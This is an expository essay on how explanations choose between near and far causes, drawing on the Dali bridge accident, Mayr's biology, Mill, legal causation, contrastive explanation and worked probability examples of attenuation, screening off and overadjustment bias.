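# Proximal and Distal Causes in Explanation

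## What makes a cause near or far

A proximal cause of an event is few or no steps away from it, while a distal cause acts on it through intermediate steps. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers, physicians and biologists all use some version of this distinction, under names such as proximate and remote, immediate and underlying, or near and far. They need it because any event has more causes than anyone could list, so an explanation must omit nearly all of them. For the philosopher David Lewis, to explain an event is to provide "some information about its causal history", which includes everything that contributed to the event, however remote. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the philosophy and psychology of explanation and concluded that people pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number and treat those as the explanation.

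The collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge shows how long a causal history can be. On 26 March 2024 the containership *Dali* struck one of the bridge's piers, much of the bridge fell into the river, and six highway workers died. In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced these events back to a label on a signal wire. The label, a printed sleeve, sat too far along the wire, and the thickened end would not go fully into its terminal block. The wire eventually lost contact. A high-voltage breaker then opened and cut the power to a transformer, which blacked out the ship's low-voltage supply. This stopped the steering pumps and the pump that sent cooling water to the main engine. The engine shut itself down, as its builders had configured it to do when water pressure dropped, and the ship swung towards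 the pier.

Whether a cause is near or far depends on the effect being explained. The loose wire is many steps from the collapse of the bridge, but it is the immediate cause of the breaker's opening. Every cause is near to some effect, so no event is distal in itself. The NTSB accordingly named different causes for different outcomes. It attributed the ship's contact with the pier to the blackout and the wire, and the crew's failure to recover propulsion to the short time they had so close to the bridge. It added a lack of countermeasures against ship strikes as a cause of the collapse and the deaths, and the lack of any quick way to warn the workers as a further cause of the deaths.

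Those last two causes are not on the path that starts with the label. Nothing aboard the *Dali* made the bridge vulnerable. Other causes joined the path partway. For example, the ship's breakers were in manual mode, so the first blackout lasted 58 seconds instead of the 10 it would have lasted in automatic mode. A causal history branches, and a causal chain is one path through it, in which each event brings about the next.

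### Chains and mere sequences

A car engine gives a much shorter chain. The owner skips a service (A), the coolant pump fails (B), and the engine overheats (E). In the notation A→B→E, each arrow means "brings about". B is the proximal cause of E, and A is a distal one. B is also the mediator, the intermediate event through which A causes E. A is the proximal cause of B, and it has causes of its own. If the owner skipped the service for lack of money, A is a mediator between the lack of money and B.

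Miller defines a root cause as an uncaused event in a causal chain. He also observes that physical events have causes going back to the Big Bang, so almost nothing strictly meets this definition. In practice, a root cause is one that the person explaining leaves unexplained, so the skipped service is the root cause for anyone whose explanation stops there.

A mechanism consists of the parts and processes by which a cause produces its effect. A working pump pushes coolant through the engine block, where it picks up heat, and on to the radiator, where it releases the heat. The mechanism behind the arrow from B to E is that the coolant stops moving when the pump stops, so the block gets hotter. The arrow from A to B has a different mechanism, perhaps a worn seal that a mechanic would have replaced.

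An absence, such as a skipped service, can be a cause on the interventionist account that the philosopher Lauren Ross and the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler adopt in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*. On this account, a cause is a factor that one could change and thereby change the effect, and it need not touch the effect physically. If booking the service would have kept the pump running, skipping it was a cause of the failure.

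The same test distinguishes a chain from two events that merely follow one another. Suppose the skipped service leaves the coolant low, and a week later the owner drives up a long mountain road in a heatwave. The engine overheats, though it would not have done so with full coolant, or on a flat road. The skipped service came before the climb, but booking the service would not have prevented the climb, so no arrow joins the two, and each has its own arrow to the overheating.

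The psychologist Denis Hilton and his colleagues classify chains by differences like this, and Miller gives everyday examples. In a temporal chain, one event comes first, but the order is irrelevant and neither event affects the other, as when two people each flip a coin and win if both coins land heads. In an unfolding chain, the earlier event strongly constrains the later one, as when someone presses a switch, current flows and a lamp lights. The engine's A→B→E is an unfolding chain.

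Their other types include opportunity chains, in which an earlier event only enables a later one, as installing the switch enables someone to press it. In a coincidental chain, one event leads to another that it does not generally cause, as when a cigarette burns down a house. In another type, one event pre-empts a second that would have had the same result, as when a woman unlocks the car with her key just before her husband presses the remote. The type of chain affects the explanation people give, which is one reason experiments on "chains" do not all measure the same thing.

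### Four kinds of distance

In the strictest sense, a cause's distance from its effect is the number of steps between them, which depends on how much detail an account includes. In NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025), the agency's press release on the same accident, a loose wire makes a breaker open, blackouts follow, and the ship loses propulsion and steering near the bridge. This version is as true as the longer one, but it omits the transformer and the cooling pump, which puts the wire several steps closer to the accident.

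Adding or removing links in a causal chain does not change the order of events, so the loose wire still comes before the blackout. If A causes B and B causes E, we can therefore safely say that B is nearer to E than A is. But A is exactly two steps from E only if we draw the chain with only B between them. If we leave B out, A becomes a direct cause of E.

Causes more steps back in a chain often occur earlier. KSL's *Misplaced wire label, other mishaps likely caused collision, Baltimore bridge collapse* recounts that the label was put in the wrong place during the ship's construction, years before the accident. But an earlier cause need not be upstream of a later one. Ross and Kendler discuss a model of stomach cancer in which a person's genes and a diet high in processed meat both raise the risk. The genes are there first, but they do not cause the diet, and a change in either factor alters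 the risk even if the other stays the same. Ross and Kendler call these parallel causes, and they warn that some of the medical literature labels the genes "distal" merely because they came first.

"Proximal" and "distal" first described position in space. In anatomy the elbow is proximal and the wrist distal, because the elbow is nearer the centre of the body. The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger, whose history of the terms Ross and Kendler retell, thinks that physics then added the idea that closer causes are stronger, because some forces weaken with distance. Closer causes are often no stronger, though. A decision in Washington can determine who gets health care on the other side of the country, and if an engine fails because a garage never serviced the car, it makes no difference whether that garage was next door or fifty miles away. Krieger wanted medicine to give up both terms because of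 such confusions. Ross and Kendler would keep them and have writers specify whether they mean causal order, order in time or something else. Their solution seems better, since causal order is worth having a name for.

Level of detail is the sense that people most easily mistake for nearness. Suppose someone reports that the pump's impeller, the bladed wheel that drives the coolant, stopped turning, instead of that the pump failed. They have described the pump's failure in more detail, but they have not identified a separate event between that failure and the overheating. A Harvard page on the drivers of health gives Krieger's more general point that levels "coexist simultaneously, not sequentially", unlike near and far events.

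Real cases tend to mix grain with sequence. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes in disease, treats tobacco smoke as a cause that one can study at many levels, from political and economic conditions through the individual smoker down to cells and molecules. These levels differ partly in grain, but they also partly form a chain, because the industry's marketing comes before the smoking and the damage to cells comes after it. Anyone who reads the list purely as levels will miss the mediators.

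The kind of factor also does not determine whether a cause is near or far. Public-health models commonly treat social conditions as far causes and biology as a near one. Ross and Kendler point to studies that show the reverse order. Parents' gene variants, including those the child did not inherit, influence the home the parents provide, and the home influences how much education the child completes. Here the parents' genes are the far cause, and museum trips and challenging dinner conversation are nearer ones.

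### Proximate and ultimate causes in biology

Biologists draw a similar-sounding but different distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started its migration south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, which he considered equally legitimate. A cold air mass had passed over that day. The shortening days had already made the bird ready to migrate. Its genetic constitution makes it respond in this way, unlike that of the screech owl nesting next to it. It also eats insects, so it would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Mayr called the weather and the response to day length proximate causes, and the genes and the lack of winter food ultimate causes. He thought a complete understanding required both.

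The ultimate causes of the warbler's departure answer a different question from the proximate ones, so they don't belong at the far end of the same chain. A shortage of food in January cannot be an early link in a chain that ends in August, because this warbler had not starved and the winter in question still lay ahead of it. Natural selection acted on the bird's ancestors over many thousands of generations, and it explains why warblers have a disposition to leave at all, when screech owls do not, while the cold air explains why this bird left on the 25th and not some days earlier. Brown (2020), in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, describes the contrast as one between mechanisms in an individual and historical, statistical causes in a population. In the car example, the nearest counterpart to an ultimate cause is the reason manufacturers fit coolant pumps, which is not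 an earlier event of the same sort as a skipped service.

People who miss the difference between proximal and distal causes can argue when they don't actually disagree. In an example Mayr borrowed, earlier writers had explained tadpoles' legs as an adaptation to life on land. An experimenter then found that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpoles made them grow legs, long before they could live on land. The experiment showed what triggers the growth, but not why frogs evolved to develop legs.

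Two years after Mayr's paper the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, a student of animal behaviour, divided the subject into four questions. Asked of the warbler, they would run as follows:

- Mechanism: what in the bird and its surroundings sets off the flight?
- Development: how does the capacity to migrate arise as the bird grows up?
- Function: what does migrating do for survival and reproduction?
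- Evolutionary history: by what steps did migration arise from ancestors that stayed put?

Mechanism and development fall on Mayr's proximate side, and function and evolutionary history fall on the ultimate side, so "ultimate" has two meanings. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, complains that the word conflates a contrast between immediate and historical causes with a contrast between mechanism and adaptive function, and recommends that biologists abandon it. Of the two meanings, only the historical one resembles a long causal history.

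Biologists also dispute how sharply Mayr's two kinds of cause can be separated. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, grant that migration fits his scheme, because birds do not change the seasons by leaving. Peacocks are harder to fit, because peahens' preferences select for the males' tails while variation in the tails selects for the preferences. Earthworms change the soil they live in, and so change the selection acting on their own water-balance organs. On this view, called reciprocal causation, what happens within individual lives also belongs in evolutionary explanations. Shan (2024), in *The Debate over Proximate and Ultimate Causation in Biology*, finds that the controversy has continued for more than sixty years. Even so, *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, which objects to Mayr's strict separation, accepts as "valid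 and non-contentious" his point that the two kinds of cause address different questions.

### The preference for the nearest mechanism

Even within a single causal chain, an explanation can cite a near cause or a far one, and institutions that investigate causes choose differently. The Global Burden of Disease statistics, which measure death and disability worldwide, assign each unit of lost health to one "proximal" cause. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* attributes this practice to the need to record a single cause of death for each patient, and argues that the practice hides many ways to prevent the losses. The NTSB, by contrast, traced its official probable cause back past the loss of steering and the blackout to the placement of a label.

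A common claim is that people reduce everyday explanations to the nearest mechanism. On this view, they would say that an engine overheated because the pump failed, and leave out the skipped service that led to the failure. The claim combines two preferences, one for the last event before the outcome and one for an account of how the parts produced it. Someone could easily have either preference without the other.

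## Philosophical accounts of how one cause is picked out

Causal selection is the singling out of one or a few causes as "the cause" of an effect. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it follows any rules. Some think the choice only reflects what the person asking happens to care about. Others think people choose in regular ways, often for good reasons. A preference for near causes would be one such regularity, but few on either side think a cause deserves selection merely because it is close to its effect.

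### The whole cause

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill is the classic sceptic about singling out one cause. In *A System of Logic* he imagines a person who eats a certain dish and dies of it. People would call eating the dish the cause of death, but someone else might eat it and live. Death invariably follows only from a combination of conditions, such as the dish, the person's constitution, his health that day and perhaps even the weather. For Mill the real cause is the whole set of conditions, including negative ones such as the absence of anything that would have saved him. Every condition was necessary, so none has a better claim than the others to be called the cause.

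Mill showed how easily we can call different conditions the cause of the same event. We can correctly say that a stone thrown into water sinks because the earth attracts it, because it is near enough for the earth's attraction to outweigh that of other bodies, or because it is denser than water. He took "the capricious manner in which we select from among the conditions" as proof that the distinction between a cause and a condition has no scientific basis.

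He also noticed the preference for near causes and called it an "illusion". Most conditions of the diner's death were states that might have lasted for years, but eating the dish was an event, and it completed the set of conditions. Death followed without further delay, so eating the dish seemed more closely connected with it than the other conditions were. This explains why people might favour the last event over standing conditions such as the diner's constitution, which did not make him eat the dish. It does not explain why they would favour B over A in a chain A→B→E, where both are events and A causes B.

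Mill discusses one true chain of causes, in which an army is surprised because its sentinel was off his post, and the sentinel was off his post because someone had bribed him. A reviewer had objected that only whatever drew the sentinel away could be a cause, since an absence exerts no force. Mill replied that the bribe led to the surprise only through the absence, so anyone who accepts the bribe as the remote cause must accept the absence as the proximate one. Mill gave neither cause priority.

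"Capricious" seems too strong a word even for Mill's own examples, because a choice that varies with what the hearer knows can still be predictable. In answering the same reviewer, Mill offered something close to a rule, that speakers name a condition their hearers may need to learn about. Nobody explains a death from poison by saying that the victim had a body. But if Faust and the spirit Mephistopheles both took poison and only Faust died, his having a body would be a good explanation.

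Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, discuss Mill alongside David Lewis, who wrote in 1973 about how we single out one cause that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". Lewis wanted to know what makes something a cause at all, whether or not anyone would mention it. He later took the same approach to explanation. Suppose one person blames a car crash on a bald tyre, another on the driver's drunkenness, and a third on the bad upbringing that made him reckless. Lewis thought all three could agree about the crash's causal history but differ over which part is most salient for some inquiry. One may want the most remarkable part, and another the most blameworthy or the easiest to remedy. The upbringing is a much more distal cause than the tyre, but it is equally part of that history.

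### Where tracing stops

Courts have to select causes carefully because they must decide whether a defendant caused the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges and ordinary speakers rely on the same principles. Both pick out abnormal events and free, deliberate human acts as causes. People call a dropped cigarette a cause of a fire because it departs from the usual course of things, but they treat oxygen as a background condition because it is present in buildings whether or not they burn.

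These principles also determine how far back people trace causes. Suppose someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and an ordinary breeze carries the flames into a forest. Hart and Honoré would trace the forest fire through the breeze to the cigarette. But if the flames are about to die out when a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, the second person caused the forest fire, even though the fire still depended on the cigarette. Hart and Honoré wrote that a deliberate act is both a barrier and a goal. People trace an effect back through intermediate causes to the deliberate act, as they trace a death through the arsenic in the body to the poisoner, but they don't usually go on to ask what made the poisoner do it.

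Distance from the effect plays no part in how Hart and Honoré select a cause. They would select the near cause if it is someone pouring petrol, but would go back to the far cause if the near one is a breeze. The NTSB's investigation of the *Dali* follows a similar pattern. It traced the accident back through the mechanical failures to a misplaced label, which was abnormal but not a deliberate attempt to cause harm.

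But what counts as abnormal depends on the standard of comparison, which partly supports the sceptics. Hart and Honoré themselves pointed out that a peasant may blame a famine on drought while an international food authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves. In their 2024 chapter *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, the philosophers Bebb and Beebee discuss a more fanciful case. Lightning starts a forest fire while scientists on Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen scarce, watch through a telescope. The forest rangers would presumably name the lightning as the cause, and the Venusians would name the oxygen.

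By the 1980s philosophers, historians and lawyers had proposed many criteria for selecting one cause among several, which Hesslow (1988) compared in *The problem of causal selection*. People might select whatever immediately preceded the effect, whatever was abnormal, or whatever they had not expected. Hesslow distinguished the last two because an event can be abnormal without anyone knowing it, whereas whether it is unexpected depends on someone's state of mind. People might also discount a cause if something else would have taken its place. The economic historian Robert Fogel used this reasoning to argue that railways mattered less to American growth than people supposed, since canals could have carried much of the traffic.

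Hesslow thought that most people would find some truth in each criterion. Nearness is one of them, but one of his examples counts heavily against it. When a person moves an arm, the muscles contract because the motor nerves have released acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. Few causes could be nearer to the movement, yet nobody would mention acetylcholine when explaining why he moved his arm.

His own solution was that an explanation always involves a comparison, and that the selected cause is whatever makes the difference between the cases compared. Schweder (1999), in *Causal explanation and explanatory selection*, similarly argued that the asker's presuppositions supply a reference class and help determine which factor is explanatory. This would partly explain the appeal of near causes. If we compare a thing with itself a moment earlier, its lasting features are the same in both cases,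 so the difference is the latest change.

### Changing the contrast

Bas van Fraassen had already applied the idea of comparison to questions in *The Scientific Image* (1980). "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. Each version needs a different answer. Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that an answer to such a question must cite a cause that has no counterpart in the case where the outcome did not occur. For example, paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. If Jones has paresis, his syphilis explains why he developed it rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but not why he developed it rather than Doe, who also had syphilis.

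The overheated car illustrates how a contrast affects the choice between a near and a far cause. Suppose its owner skipped last spring's service and the coolant pump failed this morning. A neighbour has the same model with the same mileage but had hers serviced.

| Case | Service skipped | Pump failed | Engine overheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| This car today | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This car last week | Yes | No | No |
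| The neighbour's car today | No | No | No |

If the owner asks why the engine overheated today when it ran well last week, the answer is the pump. The skipped service can't explain the difference, because he had already skipped it last week. If the neighbour asks why his engine overheated and hers did not, the skipped service becomes a good answer, and probably the one she wants. Both questions are about the same causal chain, but they compare the overheating with different cases.

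The pump's failure would still pass Lipton's test when the neighbour asks, because her pump did not fail. If the service affects the engine's temperature only through the pump, then any two otherwise similar cars that differ in whether they overheated must also differ in whether their pumps failed. In a simple chain, a contrast can therefore rule out the far cause but not the near one. The contrast account was not meant to favour near causes, and this gives them only a small advantage, since a cause can pass the test without being the best answer.

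The contrast alone does not favour the service over the broken pump as the answer to the neighbour's question. Mill's remark about hearers would supply a reason to mention the service: if she already knows that the pump broke, hearing it again tells her nothing. Van Fraassen would appeal to the kind of answer that the asker counts as relevant, which he made a separate part of every why-question. A mechanic may want to know which part to replace, while the neighbour may want to know what an owner could have done. But Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on relevance, so that almost anything could explain almost anything else. If they are right, the contrast account provides a principled way to identify differences, but the choice among them depends on the asker's interests.

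Contrasts also fail to separate some causes that people sharply distinguish. In an example that Bebb and Beebee discuss, Jack promises to water his neighbour's houseplant but forgets, and the plant dies. It would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it. People supposedly call Jack's failure to water the plant a cause of its death, but not the Queen's failure to do so. Yet the contrast is the same in both cases, between watering the plant and not watering it.

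### What selection is for

Another defense of selection appeals to what people gain by it. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a student who has just failed a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All three statements may be true, but only her drinking is something she could sensibly change. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that calling something "the cause" generally picks out a suitable target for intervention. The drinking is a distal cause, since her poor concentration and wrong answers came between it and the grade.

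The philosopher James Woodward develops this defence in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, a preprint posted in 2026. He argues that psychologists have found too much order in people's choices for selection to be arbitrary. If a fire needs both dry leaves and a lit match, people tend to select whichever is rarer. If either of two causes would have been enough alone, they tend to select the more common one. A formula that combines a cause's necessity and sufficiency reproduces both patterns, but Woodward also wants to know why choosing this way would be rational.

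His main answer is that selected causes tend to be the best ones to intervene on. Where dry leaves are nearly always lying about, someone who wants a fire should bring a match. Someone who wants to prevent a fire could remove either the match or the leaves. The match is therefore the better target for one goal and no worse for the other. Suppose instead that two diseases are each fatal on their own, and one is much more common. Preventing the common disease would save more people, so it makes sense to select it as the cause.

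People do not always pick out causes that are good targets for intervention. They readily name lightning, which is rare, as the cause of a fire, even though nobody can easily start or stop it. Woodward acknowledges this and would like experiments to test whether the difficulty of intervening affects selection separately from rarity.

A harder case comes from an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, in which a ball would go through a gate only if two other balls both got past their blockers. When both were blocked, participants were equally likely to pick either blocking as the reason the ball did not go through, regardless of how usual each blocking was. Woodward's account predicts that people will prefer the more usual blocking if they want to prevent the outcome, and will have no preference if they want to reproduce it. He can explain the result by assuming that they want to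 reproduce it, but he needs the opposite assumption for the case of the two diseases. Without an independent way to tell which goal people have, the account is too easy to fit to the data.

Woodward's example of malnutrition is useful for comparing near and far causes. In it, malnutrition does not kill by itself but weakens the immune system so much that any of many infections can. A patient catches one of them and dies. Doctors and coroners will very likely record the infection, the nearer cause. If the patient had escaped that infection, another might well have killed him, but with a healthy immune system he would probably have survived them all. Feeding people is therefore a better way to prevent such deaths than fighting each infection separately, and Woodward thinks we ought to select malnutrition as the cause.

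He knows of no experiment on what people choose in cases like this. If they chose the infection, he would recommend that they change, so his claim that selection serves a purpose is partly a description of what people do and partly advice. Malnutrition is the better choice because its link to death holds whichever infection occurs, a property that Woodward calls robustness. The advice does not favour all far causes, since one whose effect depended on a particular infection would lack this advantage.

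Others have looked for principles of causal selection in scientific explanation. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, proposes that selection results from a trade-off between abstraction (how much detail an explanation leaves out) and stability. A cause's distance from its effect is not one of the two factors. Ross, in *Causal Selection and the Pathway Concept*, objects that most philosophers have studied how a single cause is chosen, although scientists often select several together. Biologists may select the factors along a whole causal pathway, and then they do not have to choose between its near and far ends.

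### Whether selection makes causation subjective

Even if selection is useful, it may be a problem for anyone who thinks that causation is a "natural" relation, meaning one that holds regardless of our interests and norms. Bebb and Beebee use the houseplant example to explain why. Suppose people are right that Jack's failure to water the plant was a cause of its death and the Queen's was not. The plant would have survived if either had watered it, and the main difference is that Jack had made a promise. If promises, which are human arrangements, help to determine what causes what, then causation is not a natural relation.

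Bebb and Beebee consider two ways to resist the argument that causation is subjective, and they do not accept its conclusion. People may be wrong about the Queen because some bias distorts their judgement. Or they may believe that both failures were causes but mention only the one worth mentioning. People often leave true things unsaid in conversation because saying them would mislead. For example, if a driver needs petrol, telling her that there is a station down the road would be true but misleading if you knew it was closed.

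Psychology alone may not settle whether the tendency to select abnormal causes is a bias. Hitchcock and Knobe think people do this because the normal alternative is easier to imagine, and regard it as a competent use of the concept of causation. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept the same psychological explanation but call the tendency a bias.

Woodward rejects an assumption behind the argument, that we have a single concept of causation which norms either affect or don't. He thinks selective judgements are one kind of causal judgement among several. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, regardless of how often each of them throws rocks or who had permission to. Similarly, the chance that a poison will kill someone who swallows it does not depend on how many people swallow it.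 For Woodward, our interests determine which causal question we ask, but the answer can still be objective. We can ask whose behaviour to change, or which acts would have saved the plant. The answer to the first question is Jack's failure to water it, while the second has many answers, including the Queen watering it.

This seems a good reply about the nature of causation, but it is less clear whether ordinary people separate the two questions. Woodward expects that people who select the match would usually agree that the leaves were also a cause, but he knew of no published experiment on this. Bebb and Beebee describe two studies that suggest different answers. Randolph Clarke and colleagues asked about a collision between a driver who had run a red light and Greta, a driver who had broken no rule. Only 38% of participants agreed even slightly that Greta was a cause, and telling people beforehand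 that the collision had many causes did not change the results. Wesley Buckwalter used a story in which a computer deleted some emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. When participants could answer that the emails were deleted because both people had logged on, over 90% did. People may recognise more causes than they appear to in experiments where they are asked about one cause at a time.

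Most of this debate concerns norms. Bebb and Beebee mention that closeness in space or time may also influence which cause people select, but they set this possibility aside. A preference for close causes would threaten objectivity less than a preference for causes that violate norms, such as broken promises, because norms don't determine whether a pump failed before an engine overheated.

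## Why a near cause carries more information about the outcome

People may have a good reason to attend to near causes even if nearness itself doesn't matter. When each step of a causal chain is uncertain, the near cause usually predicts the outcome better than the distant one does. Giving each step in the car engine example a probability shows why.

Imagine a large fleet of cars, with invented figures. Over a year, owners skip the service (A) on 20% of the cars. The coolant pump fails (B) in 50% of the cars that missed their service and in 5% of the rest. The engine overheats (E) in 90% of the cars with a failed pump and in 10% of the others, for unrelated reasons such as a leaking hose. If P(B|A) means the probability of B given A, then:

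- P(A) = 0.2
- P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(B|not A) = 0.05
- P(E|B) = 0.9 and P(E|not B) = 0.1

Suppose also that skipping the service affects the engine only through the pump, and that skipped services, pump failures and overheating share no hidden causes.

A pump failure raises the chance of overheating by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The skipped service takes more working out, because a car that missed its service may still have a working pump:

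- P(E|A) = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.50
- P(E|not A) = (0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.1) = 0.14

Skipping the service therefore raises the chance of overheating by 0.36, less than half as much as a pump failure does. A quicker way to get the same figure is to multiply the effects of the two steps. Skipping the service raises the chance of a pump failure by 0.45, and a pump failure raises the chance of overheating by 0.8, which gives 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36.

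The same multiplication works for any chain of yes-or-no events with a single route through it. No number in the product can exceed 1, so a cause further back can never make a bigger difference than a nearer one, and it makes a smaller one unless the link between them is perfect. This weakening is called attenuation. If a shortage of money raised the chance that owners skip the service by 0.5, and affected the engine in no other way, it would raise the chance of overheating by only 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18.

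### What the far cause adds once the near one is known

The skipped service is a useful warning only until someone checks the pump.

| What we know about a car | Chance that it overheats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Service skipped | 50% |
| Service done | 14% |
| Pump failed, service skipped | 90% |
| Pump failed, service done | 90% |
| Pump working, service skipped | 10% |
| Pump working, service done | 10% |

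Once we know the state of the pump, learning the service history doesn't change the chance of overheating, so the pump screens off the service from the overheating. The service doesn't screen off the pump, because among cars that all missed their service, a pump failure still raises the chance of overheating by 0.8. But screening off alone doesn't prove that two causes form a chain. Air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and a storm, so it screens off the reading from the storm even though the reading is not a far cause of the storm.

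We can use information theory to measure the pump's advantage in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, and the uncertainty about an event with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For a car we know nothing about, p is 0.212 and the uncertainty about overheating is about 0.75 bits. Checking the pump reduces this to 0.47 bits on average, so the pump carries about 0.28 bits of information about the outcome. Checking the service record reduces it only to 0.67 bits, so the service carries about 0.08 bits.

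According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, if A affects E only through B, then A carries no more information about E than B does, and no more about E than about B. The service record accordingly provides about 0.16 bits of information about the pump, which is closer to it in the causal chain, and half as much about the engine.

### When the near cause loses its advantage

The inequality allows A and B to raise the chance of E equally. Suppose the pump failed in every car that missed its service and in no other car. Then A and B would occur in the same cars, and each would raise the chance of overheating by 0.8. The link from B to E can be as uncertain as before, provided the link from A to B is certain. Aboard the *Dali*, the main engine was set to shut down when the cooling water lost pressure. If little else was likely to stop the engine, the loss of pressure predicted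 what came next almost as well as the shutdown itself.

Screening off is undefined in a fully deterministic chain, because no car has both a failed pump and a completed service, so P(E|B, not A) has no value. The philosopher Sober therefore takes probabilistic theories of causation to assume that the probabilities linking causes to effects lie strictly between 0 and 1.

If A can also lead to E by a second route, B no longer screens off A. Skipping the service might also leave the coolant low, which can overheat an engine even when its pump works. Say this raises the chance of overheating with a working pump from 0.1 to 0.3. Someone who has checked the pump and found it sound then still has a reason to ask about the service. If the low coolant raised that chance to 0.8, the far cause (the service) would carry more information about overheating than the near one (the pump), about 0.27 bits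 against 0.21.

A near cause also fails to screen off a distal one when a hidden common cause affects both the distal cause and the outcome. If owners who skip services also tend to tow heavy trailers uphill, the service record would help predict overheating even among cars with sound pumps.

People seem to reason as if they suspected such connections. *Close Does Count* (Burnett, 2005) describes an experiment in which 18 students learned a four-step causal chain, A→B→C→D. In one version, a shrimp's level of a certain neurotransmitter affected how long it fled from danger, which affected its sleep cycle, which affected its weight. The students then judged whether D was present from the states of the other three. Given C's state, A and B should not have mattered. The students relied on C most, with an average weight of 29.9, but they also gave a weight of 9.2 to B and 7.4 to A. The gap between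 B and A could easily have been chance, so this is weak evidence that people discount causes by distance. It is better evidence that they keep using far causes after the near one has made them redundant. Burnett considers this sensible because most people's knowledge of a causal system has gaps.

### Making a real cause disappear

If every owner in the fleet had booked the service, the share of cars overheating would have fallen from 21% to 14%. A mechanic who looked only at cars with failed pumps might wrongly conclude that servicing is a waste of money, because 90% of those cars overheated whether or not they had been serviced.

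Researchers make the mechanic's mistake when they adjust for a mediator. Adjusting for a variable means comparing cases that have the same value of it, which is right when the variable influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. When the variable lies on the path between them, adjusting blocks that path and leaves only the direct effect, the part that passes through no mediator in the model. In the engine's simple chain, the direct effect is zero, but the total effect by all routes is still 0.36. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, named this error overadjustment bias.

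Green and Popham (2019), in *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position*, give an example using data from 1,248 people aged 35 in the west of Scotland. The odds of poor health were 2.43 times as high among those who had left school by 16 as among the rest. Adjusting for occupation reduced the ratio to 1.64, and adjusting for income as well reduced it to 1.44, with a margin of error that comfortably included no effect. Education largely determines what job a person gets, and the job determines the income, so the adjustments removed much of what education does. The lower ratio therefore doesn't show that education hardly matters, though a reader could easily take it that way.

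Green and Popham recommend comparing total effects instead, adjusting each factor only for the ones before it. Under their assumed causal order, this gives odds ratios of 2.43 for education, 2.33 for manual work and 1.68 for low income. The estimated effect is largest for the most distal factor and smallest for the most proximal, the opposite of what attenuation along a single chain would produce. This is quite possible, because education can affect health by several routes. But the margins of error overlap widely, so the study was too small to establish the ranking.

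The mistake is common enough to have a name, the "Table 2 fallacy". *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces the term to a 2013 article by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland, who objected to papers that list every adjusted coefficient in one table as though they all measured the same kind of effect. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of studies of multiple risk factors found that about seven in ten had adjusted every factor for all the others.

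Overadjustment can make a far cause look stronger as well as weaker. Smit and colleagues simulated a population in which education lowered the risk of breast cancer by discouraging smoking but raised it more by other routes. Overall, higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removed only the protective route, so the estimate rose to 13 points. To estimate the total effect of a far cause, a researcher therefore has to decide what lies on its path before choosing what to adjust for. *Prevalence and Determinants of Unintended Pregnancy in Mchinji District, Malawi* follows such a method, from the epidemiologist Cesar Victora and his colleagues, who arranged causes in a hierarchy because they thought poverty rarely causes illness directly but contributes indirectly to most of it.

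### Whether screening off makes a better explanation

The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon drew a stronger conclusion from screening off in the long dispute over the units of selection, which concerns whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) gives the example of a herd of deer in which the swifter animals escape predators more often and leave more offspring. Their genes help to make them swift. But a wolf catches a slow deer regardless of which genes, or what old injury, made it slow. Once we know the deer's phenotype, meaning its bodily traits and behaviour, learning its genotype does not improve our estimate of how many offspring it will leave.

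Brandon argued in 1984 that this identifies the level at which selection acts, which for the deer is the whole organism. He also held that the phenotype gives the better explanation. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock questioned whether that claim followed from screening off and offered two counterexamples. Brandon (1997) still defended the claim in *Discussion*, arguing that both counterexamples fail.

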